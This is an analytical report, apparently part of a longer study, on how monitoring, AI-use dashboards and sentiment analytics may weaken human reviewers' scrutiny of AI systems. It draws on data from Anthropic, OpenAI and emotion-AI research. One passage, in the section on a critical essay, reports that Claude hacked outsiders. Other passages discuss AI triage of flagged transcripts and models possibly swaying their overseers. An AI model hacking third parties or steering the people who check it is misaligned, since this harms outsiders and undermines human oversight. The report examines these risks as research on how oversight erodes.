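Employers could easily use these dashboards to set targets for AI use, but the dashboards aren't evidence that any employer has done so. The claim that Meta's performance reviews rewarded AI adoption is still unproven.

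### Contractors who must not use AI

OpenAI pays contractors to check its AI by assessing users' prompts and its chatbot's replies. It removed some of them from projects after discovering that they had used AI to do the assessments, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. OpenAI may have recognised AI-written text in the work it received, so the removals do not prove that it ran monitoring software on the contractors' computers.

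The case does show why an employer might reasonably monitor its reviewers. If a contractor asks one chatbot to judge another's answer and submits that verdict, no person has reviewed the answer. OpenAI would be paying for human judgement but training or testing its models on a chatbot's. Without some check on how contractors work, it might never find out.

OpenAI penalised its contractors for using AI, while former Meta employees say they were put at a disadvantage for not using it enough. A company could easily apply both rules to the same person. It might forbid a reviewer to use AI in her assessments but count her AI use along with everyone else's, so that she could satisfy one rule only by doing badly on the other.

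### How being counted could lower scrutiny

Software that counts how often a reviewer uses AI or overrides it could make her less strict without giving her any argument or changing her opinion of the AI. This effect would depend on several causal steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Software counts how much each person uses AI, and managers can see the figure | Documented: Anthropic's tools offer such counts by name |
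| Software counts how often each person overrides AI, and managers can see the figure | Inferred: none of the cases above documents it |
| Employees know that software is recording their work | Documented at Meta and at Co-op Legal Services |
| They expect low AI use to cost them | Alleged: the plaintiffs say that it counted against them at Meta |
| They expect frequent overrides to cost them | Inferred |
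| They reject fewer outputs, or use AI to do the checking | Inferred |
| More faulty outputs get through | Inferred |

A reviewer who expects a cost has a reason to approve more, and a simple model shows how strong it could be. Let *p* be the chance, in her estimate, that an output is faulty. Missing a fault costs her *v*, perhaps in reputation or conscience, and wrongly rejecting a sound output costs her *w*. If she also expects every recorded override to cost her *k*, approving costs her *pv* on average and rejecting costs her (1 − *p*)*w* + *k*. She does better by rejecting only when

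*p* > (*w* + *k*) / (*v* + *w*).

Suppose *v* is 10 and *w* is 1. If nobody counts overrides, *k* is 0 and she rejects any output that she thinks has more than a 9 per cent chance of being faulty. If she expects a penalty of 2 for an override, *k* is 2 and the threshold rises to 27 per cent. She will now approve an output that she thinks has a 20 per cent chance of being faulty. A survey of her attitudes would not detect this change, because she trusts the AI as much as before.

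Over time she might also get worse at spotting faults, because a reviewer who expects to approve nearly everything has less reason to read closely.

If Ruth's bank instead tracked how often she used its assistant, she could raise her count by having the assistant summarise each file before she judged the tool's recommendation. Her override rate might not change at first, but she would depend on the assistant's summaries and could miss whatever they left out.

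Telling staff about the monitoring would not prevent either effect. Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells employee survey software, told Human Resources Director that "listening" to staff is open and carries no penalties, while monitoring is often secret and punitive. Openness is fairer to employees, but a reviewer can adapt only to a count that she knows about or suspects, and one on her own dashboard could change her verdicts every day. The effect on her scrutiny therefore depends on whether she expects a penalty.

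Monitoring could also make reviewers stricter. The petition at Meta suggests monitoring can turn staff against an employer's AI plans, and a resentful reviewer might look harder for faults. The effect probably depends on what the software counts. If the bank also recorded missed faults, and this raised *v* from 10 to 30, Ruth's threshold would drop back from 27 per cent to about 10 per cent. But missed faults are much harder to count than overrides.

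## Staff inside AI companies

Ruth's bank could replace its loan tool with another company's, but reviewers at an AI developer check their own employer's product, usually before anyone outside has seen it. A fault they miss can reach every customer, including organisations whose own reviewers rely on the developer's tests. Many of these reviewers also work with the model all day and own shares in the company, so they have more contact with the system and more to gain from its success than most other overseers.

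Most published data on staff inside AI companies come from Anthropic, which surveys its employees and analyses their work records. The figures mostly cover engineers, researchers or the whole workforce, and seldom separate out the people who test models or approve their release.

### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compared the hours worked by employees with those worked by interactive agents, which employees start and direct. By August 2026 the agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

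*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent one full day a week reading would get through 2 per cent of that.

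Staff don't need to read every intermediate step, but someone has to decide which 2 per cent matters, and staff increasingly leave that decision to agents too. Hochstein mentions one agent that sorts other agents' requests for attention, and agents that review other agents' work. The requests themselves are a poor guide to importance. One engineer complained that agents raise trivial issues as urgently as serious ones.

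In interactive sessions, the agent spends about 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person, and the study calls human attention the bottleneck. Some of that waiting is probably review, as with the approval steps that Smart Reports count as frictions. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an employee who felt constant pressure to work fast and "use Claude for everything". The study also describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "discouraged". That could deter a reviewer from discussing a doubt about Claude where Claude's agents can't read it.

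Some staff become overseers because the model has taken over their previous work. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a design team that used to write short texts for the company's website, such as the greetings on Claude's home page. Once Claude was writing them, the team began writing prompts and tests for Claude instead.

### How staff delegate and whom they ask

In Anthropic's survey of August 2025, engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They handed over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or dull, and kept strategy and most design decisions for themselves. These are sensible habits for an overseer because they keep human attention on work where a mistake would be serious or hard to spot.

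Staff were already delegating more to Claude. One engineer compared it to Google Maps, which he had first used only on unfamiliar routes and now followed on his daily commute, trusting that it had considered all the options. Logs of Claude Code sessions show a similar trend. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The models have improved a lot since then, so staff probably delegate even more now.

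Many employees also began taking their questions to Claude first. One estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of his questions went to Claude, and a senior engineer regretted that junior colleagues came to him less often. About half of those interviewed said their collaboration with colleagues had not changed.

Claude may be a poor judge of its own code, just as Ruth's tool is of its own recommendations. Suppose an engineer and a colleague check code independently, and each misses one fault in five. Together they miss one in 25. If the engineer instead asks the model that wrote the code to do the second check, and it repeats its mistake, one fault in five still gets through. The true figure will usually fall between the two, since a model can often find its own mistakes when asked to look again.

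Some employees also worried about the irony of automation that Bainbridge described, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision" in its study. One was more worried about losing the ability to use AI safely than about losing the ability to work without it. Some did tasks by hand to stay in practice.

The survey may overstate enthusiasm because the answers were not anonymous and the respondents were employees describing their employer's product. About half of them responded to a general notice, and only 31 per cent of those the researchers messaged directly replied, so people with strong opinions about Claude were probably overrepresented.

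### Claude's ratings of its own role

Anthropic sometimes relies on Claude for evidence about Claude. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers disclose how much of their research AI performs. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

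凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development. The company took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each task on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy, but more than 90 per cent of it involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

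Using a separate model as the rater reduces the risk that one model's mistake directly affects the result. But the two models come from the same developer and probably share some biases, including any tendency to overrate or underrate AI's contribution. Small differences in judgement could matter because about 64 per cent of the work fell between "collaboration" and "AI leads". If the rater had wrongly rated one in ten of the truly collaborative tasks as "AI leads", the error would account for about 7 of the 26 points.

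No evidence suggests that the ratings were biased, and it is hard to say whether a bias would raise or lower them. A high figure could impress investors but also alarm regulators. Anthropic could test the ratings by asking the staff who did a few hundred of the tasks to rate them without seeing Claude's answers, and by having another developer's model rate the same tasks.

People also depend on software to choose which of the agents' actions they see. 凤凰网 reports that after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. If the software ranks a serious incident too low, it may go unread.

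Outsiders can check some of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, received access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who can't see it can't judge METR's interpretation.

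### What staff expect of AI

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic staff and American adults mostly the same questions. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

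These answers show confidence in AI's power, not necessarily approval of it. An employee who expects a model to surpass her within four years might review it more strictly for that reason. Despite the gap in the headline figures, the two groups gave similar accounts of what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to staff having seen more of what AI can do.

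### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 2026), Mills reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it was safe to do so. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees held this view.

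It also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they would decide less well. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

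Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he opposed letting AI govern but thought that letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software was clearly desirable in many cases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

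Amodei's distinction fits those remarks fairly well, since driving is a safety-critical task and running a country is not that kind of task. It is less helpful for the work of overseers. Deciding whether a new model is safe to release looks like a technical task, but it also determines what a company exposes the public to, so someone who accepts the distinction still has to decide which side a safety review falls on.

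The Axios report is weak evidence about how Anthropic's staff review models. A belief about future superintelligence needn't make anyone lenient today, and people who support a handover only if it is safe have a reason to test carefully. The belief also needn't come from Claude. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", so some employees may have held it before they joined.

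### Press accounts of Anthropic's culture

Other press accounts are weaker still. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Engineers Are 'Worshipping' Claude as a Digital God* (2026) repeats a rumour from a Spectator column that some engineers revere Claude, but names none of them. The article also reports, third-hand from Futurism's account of a story in The Information, that applicants must pledge allegiance to AI safety and take a psychological test. That claim would be easy to check because it concerns a hiring procedure.

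In the critical essay *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but considers it inadequate. The essay discusses complaints by another critic, Nathan Calvin, including a documented case of Anthropic judging its own model leniently. Claude had hacked outsiders, and in a letter to Congress the company described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as a sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The company had obvious reasons of its own to prefer the milder explanation, so the letter doesn't show that Claude had influenced the people who wrote it.

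### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

The best-known case of a model apparently changing its tester's mind dates from 2022. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been talking to LaMDA, the company's conversational model, to check whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient, tried to find it a lawyer and took his case to the Washington Post. Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and the evidence did not support them. It suspended him for breaching confidentiality and fired him that July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

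Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient after long conversations with it as a tester, so the model plausibly influenced him. He was also a priest, and said that his belief rested on his religious convictions rather than on science. Colleagues who used the same model did not generally agree with him. His case shows that sympathy for a model can conflict with loyalty to its maker, since he wanted Google to seek LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, while Google wanted a product. A single case can't show how often models affect their testers.

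### Staff who became more critical

Several of the employees most exposed to the influence of working with a model and owning shares in its maker have turned against their employers, which suggests that this exposure does not simply make people uncritical. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that restricted criticism, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to departing employees' shares. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the same year, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic.

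Staff have continued to criticize their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies.

Kokotajlo and Leike objected mainly to their employer's conduct, and someone can distrust a company's management while trusting its model. Still, their departures show that neither money nor daily exposure to the model determines what every employee thinks.

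Resignations can also change the balance of opinion among staff. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 reviewers view its model favourably and 30 are critical. If 3 of the favourable reviewers and 10 of the critical ones leave, the favourable share rises from 70 to 77 per cent (67 of 87). Surveys taken before and after the resignations would seem to show reviewers becoming more favourable, even though none had changed their mind.

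### Explaining favourable attitudes

Staff may think well of a model because they own shares in the company, because the company hired people who already did, because its leaders do, because the model works well, or because the model has influenced them. More than one of these can be true of the same person.

Staff attitudes may partly reflect selection, since people often choose an AI company because they already believe the technology matters. Leaders could also shape attitudes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about AI's benefits for years, and his employees know his views. But these causes are hard to tell apart, because people who admire a company's leaders are also more likely to apply.

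The financial interest became easier to measure when Anthropic listed on the stock market, on 19 November 2026 according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). The company's employment study argues that for workers to benefit from AI adoption, technology firms should give them shares. Shares would spread the gains, but would also give more reviewers a reason to hope that a model passes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study because it came so close to the expected listing.

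Among explanations for staff attitudes toward AI, good experience with it has the strongest support in the company's data. Wilmers and colleagues found that the same employees produced more after adopting new AI tools. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* adds that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. This suggests that the agents' code is good, but it could also mean that engineers check that code less carefully and miss its faults.

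Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that Claude could influence the company's staff. In the coin-flip trial, Claude swayed professional analysts who had used it for about an hour, and Anthropic's staff use it every day. But the trial measured choices of statistical method, and no published study appears to have measured whether using a model changes what its developer's staff think of that model.

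Comparing heavy users with light users would not show which explanation is right, since using the model may lead people to like it, or liking it may lead them to use it more. But the explanations lead to different predictions, which a company could check.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Selection in hiring | Attitudes recorded before the first day of work, and again a year later |
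| Leadership | Changes in attitude after leaders' statements, among staff who use the model little as well as those who use it a lot |
| Financial interest | Attitudes of staff with and without shares who do similar work, before and after large changes in the share price |
| Good experience | Whether approval falls when a new version performs worse on tests that staff haven't seen |
| Influence by the model | Attitudes of staff assigned at random to different assistants of similar quality |

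Researchers could inexpensively survey new employees before they start and again a year later. If the share who viewed the model favourably rose only from 70 to 75 per cent, hiring would explain most of the favourable opinion among staff. If it rose from 40 to 75 per cent, something at the company had probably changed their minds. The researchers would have to keep the answers of people who left, because the departure of critics could produce part of the rise. They would also have to guarantee anonymity, because employees may hesitate to criticise their employer's main product.

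Only random assignment could isolate the model's influence. For two months, a randomly chosen half of the staff could use Claude as usual while the other half used an equally capable assistant from another developer. Both groups would then answer the same questions about Claude. With 1,300 participants, roughly the number who took the expectations survey, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. If Anthropic were reluctant to give its staff a competitor's product, it could instead vary how readily Claude offers opinions about itself and Anthropic between the two groups. In either version, researchers should also count the faults that each group catches.

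## Workplace sentiment analytics and its effects on workers

An employer that wants to know what its staff think of an AI system can ask them or buy sentiment analytics software to infer their mood. Reviewers who know that the software is scoring their mood may change what they say about the AI they check, even if the scores are wrong. Most research on such software covers workers in general, including teachers and call-centre staff, rather than AI reviewers specifically.

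Nobody knows how common the software is. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (UMSI, 2024), an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, states that more than half of large American employers use emotion AI. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) gives a similar figure, but presents it as one industry forecast for 2024.

### From a message to a score

Chats, emails and survey comments are the easiest inputs for sentiment analytics software because employers already store them. Other products analyse the pitch and pace of phone calls or the movements of faces on video. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* mentions an office chair with sensors for heart rate and breathing.

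A classifier then sorts each input into a category. It has usually learned from examples labelled by people, though a large language model can do the same job from written instructions. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), language models typically sort text into positive, neutral and negative, and sometimes "mixed". Emotion classifiers use finer categories, such as the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (joy, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise).

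The software turns these categories into numbers. Suppose Ruth, the loan reviewer, writes to a colleague, "The tool has misread a farm's seasonal income again." The classifier might give this message a 3 per cent chance of being positive, 22 per cent of being neutral and 75 per cent of being negative. A simple score is the positive chance minus the negative chance, or 0.03 − 0.75 = −0.72. If ten of her forty messages that week score −0.72 and the other thirty average +0.10, her average score for the week is about −0.1.

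Many employers look at sentiment scores for teams rather than individuals. If Ruth's seven colleagues each average +0.10, her bad week lowers the team's score from +0.10 to about +0.07. The average gives her some privacy, because her manager can't see who is unhappy, but it also makes it easy to overlook a fault that only one specialist can notice.

Some software responds to the worker directly. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* describes a call-centre system that shows a picture of a coffee cup when an agent sounds tired. The system nudges the agent without a manager ever seeing the score.

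### Why a fall in mood does not name its cause

A sentiment score describes tone, and different events can produce the same tone. Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, reports the view of Keyia Burton, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that sentiment analysis can flag a drop in a team's mood but can't show whether the workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. In a team that checks AI, the mood may also drop because the AI has got worse.

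Suppose the vendor updates Ruth's tool in the same week her bank announces a branch closure, and her team's score falls from 0.10 to 0.02. If the manager assumes the closure caused the drop, she may call a meeting about job security while the tool keeps making new mistakes. The analytics software could help by grouping the negative messages by subject. But people complain more about their tools when they are tired or worried, so even many complaints about the tool wouldn't prove that it had changed.

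Robin Erickson, who leads workforce research at The Conference Board, a business research organisation, gave Green a similar example. An employer may see from its records that staff turnover has risen from 8 to 10 per cent, but it has to ask people whether they plan to stay, and why, before it can tell whether one poor manager is responsible.

High sentiment scores are just as ambiguous. A reviewer might write cheerfully because the AI works well, because she likes her colleagues, or because she knows that software will analyze the message.

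### How loosely faces track emotion

Software that infers emotions from faces depends on a weak link between expression and feeling. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* describes a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies covering 4,487 people. On average, the expected expression appeared in about 22 per cent of emotional episodes. The correlation between the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

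Scientific American's *Darwin Was Wrong* reports that people in urban cultures scowl about 35 per cent of the time when angry. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett had earlier put the figure at about 25 per cent, in the Association for Psychological Science's *weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. On either estimate, software that looks for scowls would miss most anger.

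The software would also detect anger where there is none, because people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Suppose 5 out of 100 people in a meeting are angry, angry people scowl 35 per cent of the time, and everyone else scowls 10 per cent of the time. On average, about 2 angry people and 9 or 10 others would be scowling at any moment, so fewer than one in six scowls would come from an angry person. A reviewer studying a suspicious file may well scowl, and the software could then record careful checking as a bad mood.

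*Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025), a review of research on facial expressions, notes general agreement that certain expressions accompany certain emotions more often than chance would predict, although the relationship is weak and variable. That might be enough to detect a difference between large groups, but it is a poor basis for judging one employee. Adding other signals may not solve the problem, since *Darwin Was Wrong* reports similar variation in voices, physiology and brain activity.

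### Errors that differ between groups

Averaging many scores partly cancels out the software's random mistakes, but it doesn't correct the error when the software consistently misreads one group of people.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, measured how often emotion classifiers labeled tweets as angry when human annotators did not. They used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. People labeled the emotions in each tweet, but only African American annotators fluent in the dialect decided the labels for tweets that used it heavily.

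SpanEmo, a popular classifier, made this mistake on 25 per cent of such tweets in General American English and 60 per cent of those in the dialect. Across the whole sample, error rates for GPT and BERT-based models (BERT is an older, smaller kind of language model) were also more than twice as high for the dialect. Profanity influenced the models more than it influenced the fluent annotators, presumably because the annotators could tell banter from abuse.

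The exact rates may not carry over to an office, because the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, only three annotators were fluent in the dialect, and people tend to write more formally at work. But a gap of this size would distort team averages as well as individual scores, and a team with more speakers of the dialect would look angrier every week. The Decoder describes a similar problem with faces in a study by Lauren Rhue, where emotion-recognition software judged Black basketball players angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling.

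### How well language models read text

Language models can identify emotion in text better than human strangers can, but their labels still often differ from the author's. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to submit their own posts, 729 in all, and choose the emotions each expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Five language models and several groups of people then labelled the same posts.

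Averaged across the emotions, 38 per cent of the labels the models assigned matched the author's own, and the models found half of the author's labels. Labels assigned by people who shared the author's age group, gender and race were just as likely to match, but these people found only 29 per cent of the author's labels. The models scored 0.40 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the two rates, compared with 0.32 for people similar to the author and 0.28 for people from different backgrounds.

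Choosing among 28 labels is hard, and software that only separates positive from negative text should make fewer mistakes. The models date from 2024, and the posts were not about work. Better models will probably narrow the gap, but they can't detect a feeling the writer left out of the text.

Workers often hide their feelings. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested how well models recognise emotions a speaker is holding back. In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 66.94 on apparent emotions and 57.60 on hidden ones, while Claude fell from 66.95 to 48.16. In English, no model scored above 38.33 on hidden emotions. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

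In one test scenario, which is close to a reviewer's situation, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without suggesting any improvement, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The correct label was aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models labeled it "grievance". The models repeatedly mistook restrained resistance for hurt feelings. If Ruth wrote, "Can anyone explain how the tool handles seasonal income?", software with this weakness might classify her polite objection as distress. Her manager would then ask whether she was all right instead of asking what was wrong with the tool.

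Technical workplaces have their own vocabulary, which affects accuracy too. *Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026) describes an evaluation of 14 sentiment tools on 10 collections of software developers' messages, in which even strong models were not the best on every collection. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026), a literature review, cites a study in which large language models given no examples were worse at detecting developers' emotions than BERT-based models. An employer therefore can't assume that a tool that works on product reviews will work on fault reports, where words such as "failure" and "wrong" are routine. The employer would have to test the tool on its own staff's messages, preferably by comparing the results with what the writers say they felt.

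### Workers who hid what they felt

Inaccurate software can still change how workers behave if they believe it affects their jobs. In 2021 Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employer used emotion AI. The other nine didn't know of any at their workplace, so the researchers asked them to imagine that monitoring they already experienced, such as security cameras, could also detect their emotions.

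Participants generally saw the software as a serious invasion of privacy. Some compared records of their emotions to medical records. One social worker was content to answer a staff survey because she could decide what to reveal, but she objected to software that inferred her feelings from how she wrote or how her body reacted.

Interviewees also described what the sociologist Arlie Hochschild calls "emotional labour", which is producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. A customer service worker said that when the software judged her not "perky" enough, she received a whispered prompt to smile more. Other workers protected themselves by showing the software feelings they didn't have.

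A teacher's experience comes closest to that of someone who checks AI. Software analysed her voice and face during online lessons, and the results counted towards her performance metrics. She worried that her expression would reveal things she had chosen not to tell her employer, such as her disagreement with an automated lesson plan, so she controlled her face and lowered her voice. Her employer also used the data to coach teachers on how they should feel about their lesson plans, and warned that they might not be rehired. She recalled being told, "This is the way you should think." Although checking the automated plan was not her job, the monitoring gave her a reason to hide her opinion of it.

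In a call centre that monitored staff through their webcams, workers complained about the system only in person, so that the software would not record them. One colleague's performance review included emotion data suggesting that he was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt that he was up to the job. An immigration officer, whose workplace did not use emotion AI as far as he knew, feared that it could expose officers who disliked changes to their work.

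Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is. Nine participants were imagining how they would react, and several of those with real experience worked in customer service, where employers expect cheerfulness with or without the software. The interviews do show that some workers mask their feelings in response to emotion AI, sometimes to hide disagreement.

### What a larger survey found

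Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues asked 395 American adults to describe in their own words the benefits and risks of emotion AI at work (*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, 2023). Of these, 289 came from a sample matched to the population by age, sex and race. The other 106 came from groups the researchers thought were more exposed to harm, including people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness.

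| What participants mentioned | Share |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
| Wrong inferences that employers would believe | 36% |
| Unfair decisions about jobs, pay or promotion | 33.4% |
| No benefit to them at all | 32% |
| More support for health and well-being | 30.6% |
| Help with performance or overload | 15.4% |
| Changing their behaviour or feelings to suit the software | 7.6% |
| Refusing it, for example by leaving the job | 3.5% |

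Before writing their answers, participants rated 28 short scenarios describing possible uses of the technology, many of them helpful, such as diagnosing illness early. This could have made them view it more favourably, yet almost a third still saw no benefit for themselves.

The most important figure for oversight is the 7.6 per cent of participants who expected to change their behaviour, but it is hard to interpret. Nobody asked participants directly whether they would hide their feelings, so the true share could be much higher. But people don't always do what they predict, and most participants weren't describing software they had worked under. One participant who did expect to hide their feelings wrote of spending "a massive amount of energy masking" even when alone in the office. The effort would leave that person distracted and unproductive, which suggests that masking could also distract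 a reviewer from the files she is checking.

### Monitoring, performance and stress

Meta-analyses can estimate how strongly monitoring correlates with stress or performance, while interviews and open-ended surveys can't measure its average effect. The available meta-analyses cover electronic monitoring in general, so their results may not apply fully to software that reads emotions.

In 2022 Daniel Ravid, a management researcher at the University of New Mexico, and colleagues pooled studies of more than 23,000 people, including office workers, call-centre staff and police officers. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that the team found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but that every type of monitoring tended to go with more stress. Workers who clearly understood how their employer monitored them and what it would do with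 the data felt more fairly treated and more satisfied than those who had received little explanation.

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly or wasting the employer's resources. These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people. The two meta-analyses probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

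Siegel and colleagues add that laboratory studies probably understate the effects in real workplaces, and that performance targets and feedback may worsen the harm to workers. Ruth's dashboard, which compares her override rate with the team average, is a form of feedback.

An average effect near zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. If a bank scored its reviewers on positive tone, their tone might likewise improve while their reviewing got worse. In another study of remote workers on the freelancing site Upwork, the most productive workers became nearly 20 per cent less productive when they could switch off the monitoring software and received no explanation. Their productivity did not fall when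 the researchers presented the same freedom as a reward for good work, so how an employer explains monitoring may matter as much as the software.

Siegel and colleagues didn't measure whether monitored workers report fewer problems, which is the outcome that matters most for oversight. A monitored reviewer could be only slightly more stressed and process the same number of files, but stop reporting the faults she finds.

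### The case for listening

Defenders of sentiment analytics argue that employers need it because surveys miss too much. Anna Tavis, who chairs the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies, told Green that a survey is a "one-time snapshot" of opinion and very inaccurate. She expects data from workplace messages to replace much of what surveys do now. A team that is overloaded in March may have recovered or resigned by the annual survey in November. Some workers also see benefits. One participant in the survey by Corvite and colleagues hoped the software would alert employers when he was "overrun with work and burnt out".

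The argument is most persuasive when the employer tells staff about the software and sees only results for whole teams. Sentiment analysis might even help with oversight. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) proposes analysing the sentiment of developers' prompts to AI tools to find revealing conversations, including ones with no thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. If Ruth's bank did this with her prompts and read the flagged conversations, it could discover the problem with seasonal income without her filing a complaint.

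The evidence supports parts of this case. Ravid's finding on transparency is a good reason to disclose monitoring, and language models' advantage over human strangers suggests that they can pick up some of the feeling in a large body of text. Monitoring can also work for a physical state such as fatigue. Scientific American reports that an Australian mining company found that brainwave-tracking headbands helped cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. But a miner benefits from learning that he is about to fall asleep, while a reviewer has little to gain from her manager learning that she dislikes the company's new AI system.

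Disclosure also makes the data less reliable, because workers who know about the software can hide their feelings. Secret monitoring would produce more natural data, but Ravid's results suggest that the employer would lose its workers' goodwill, and they might discover the monitoring anyway. Reporting only team averages should give workers less reason to hide their feelings, provided that the team is large and they believe that individual results won't be reported.

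Employers also have to act on what they learn. Green cites research by Perceptyx, a company that sells employee surveys, in which 71 per cent of workers said their organisation shared survey results but only 51 per cent said improvements followed. An organisation that already ignores written complaints has little to gain from software that finds more of them. Burton recommends using passive data alongside direct questions, which is sensible because workers' answers can explain why the scores changed.

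### From masked feeling to unspoken doubt

These findings suggest that if people who oversee AI hide negative feelings because software scores their mood, they may also keep quiet about their doubts. This is an inference, since none of the studies above tested it on people who check AI. The nearest case is the teacher who concealed her disagreement with a lesson plan.

Sentiment scoring could discourage reviewers from reporting an AI tool's faults if the classifier rates any mention of a fault as negative. A reviewer could then improve her score only by reporting fewer faults or by describing them so mildly that nobody acts. If the classifier rates flat statements such as "The tool omitted the contract that ends in spring" as neutral, she can report the fault without lowering her score.

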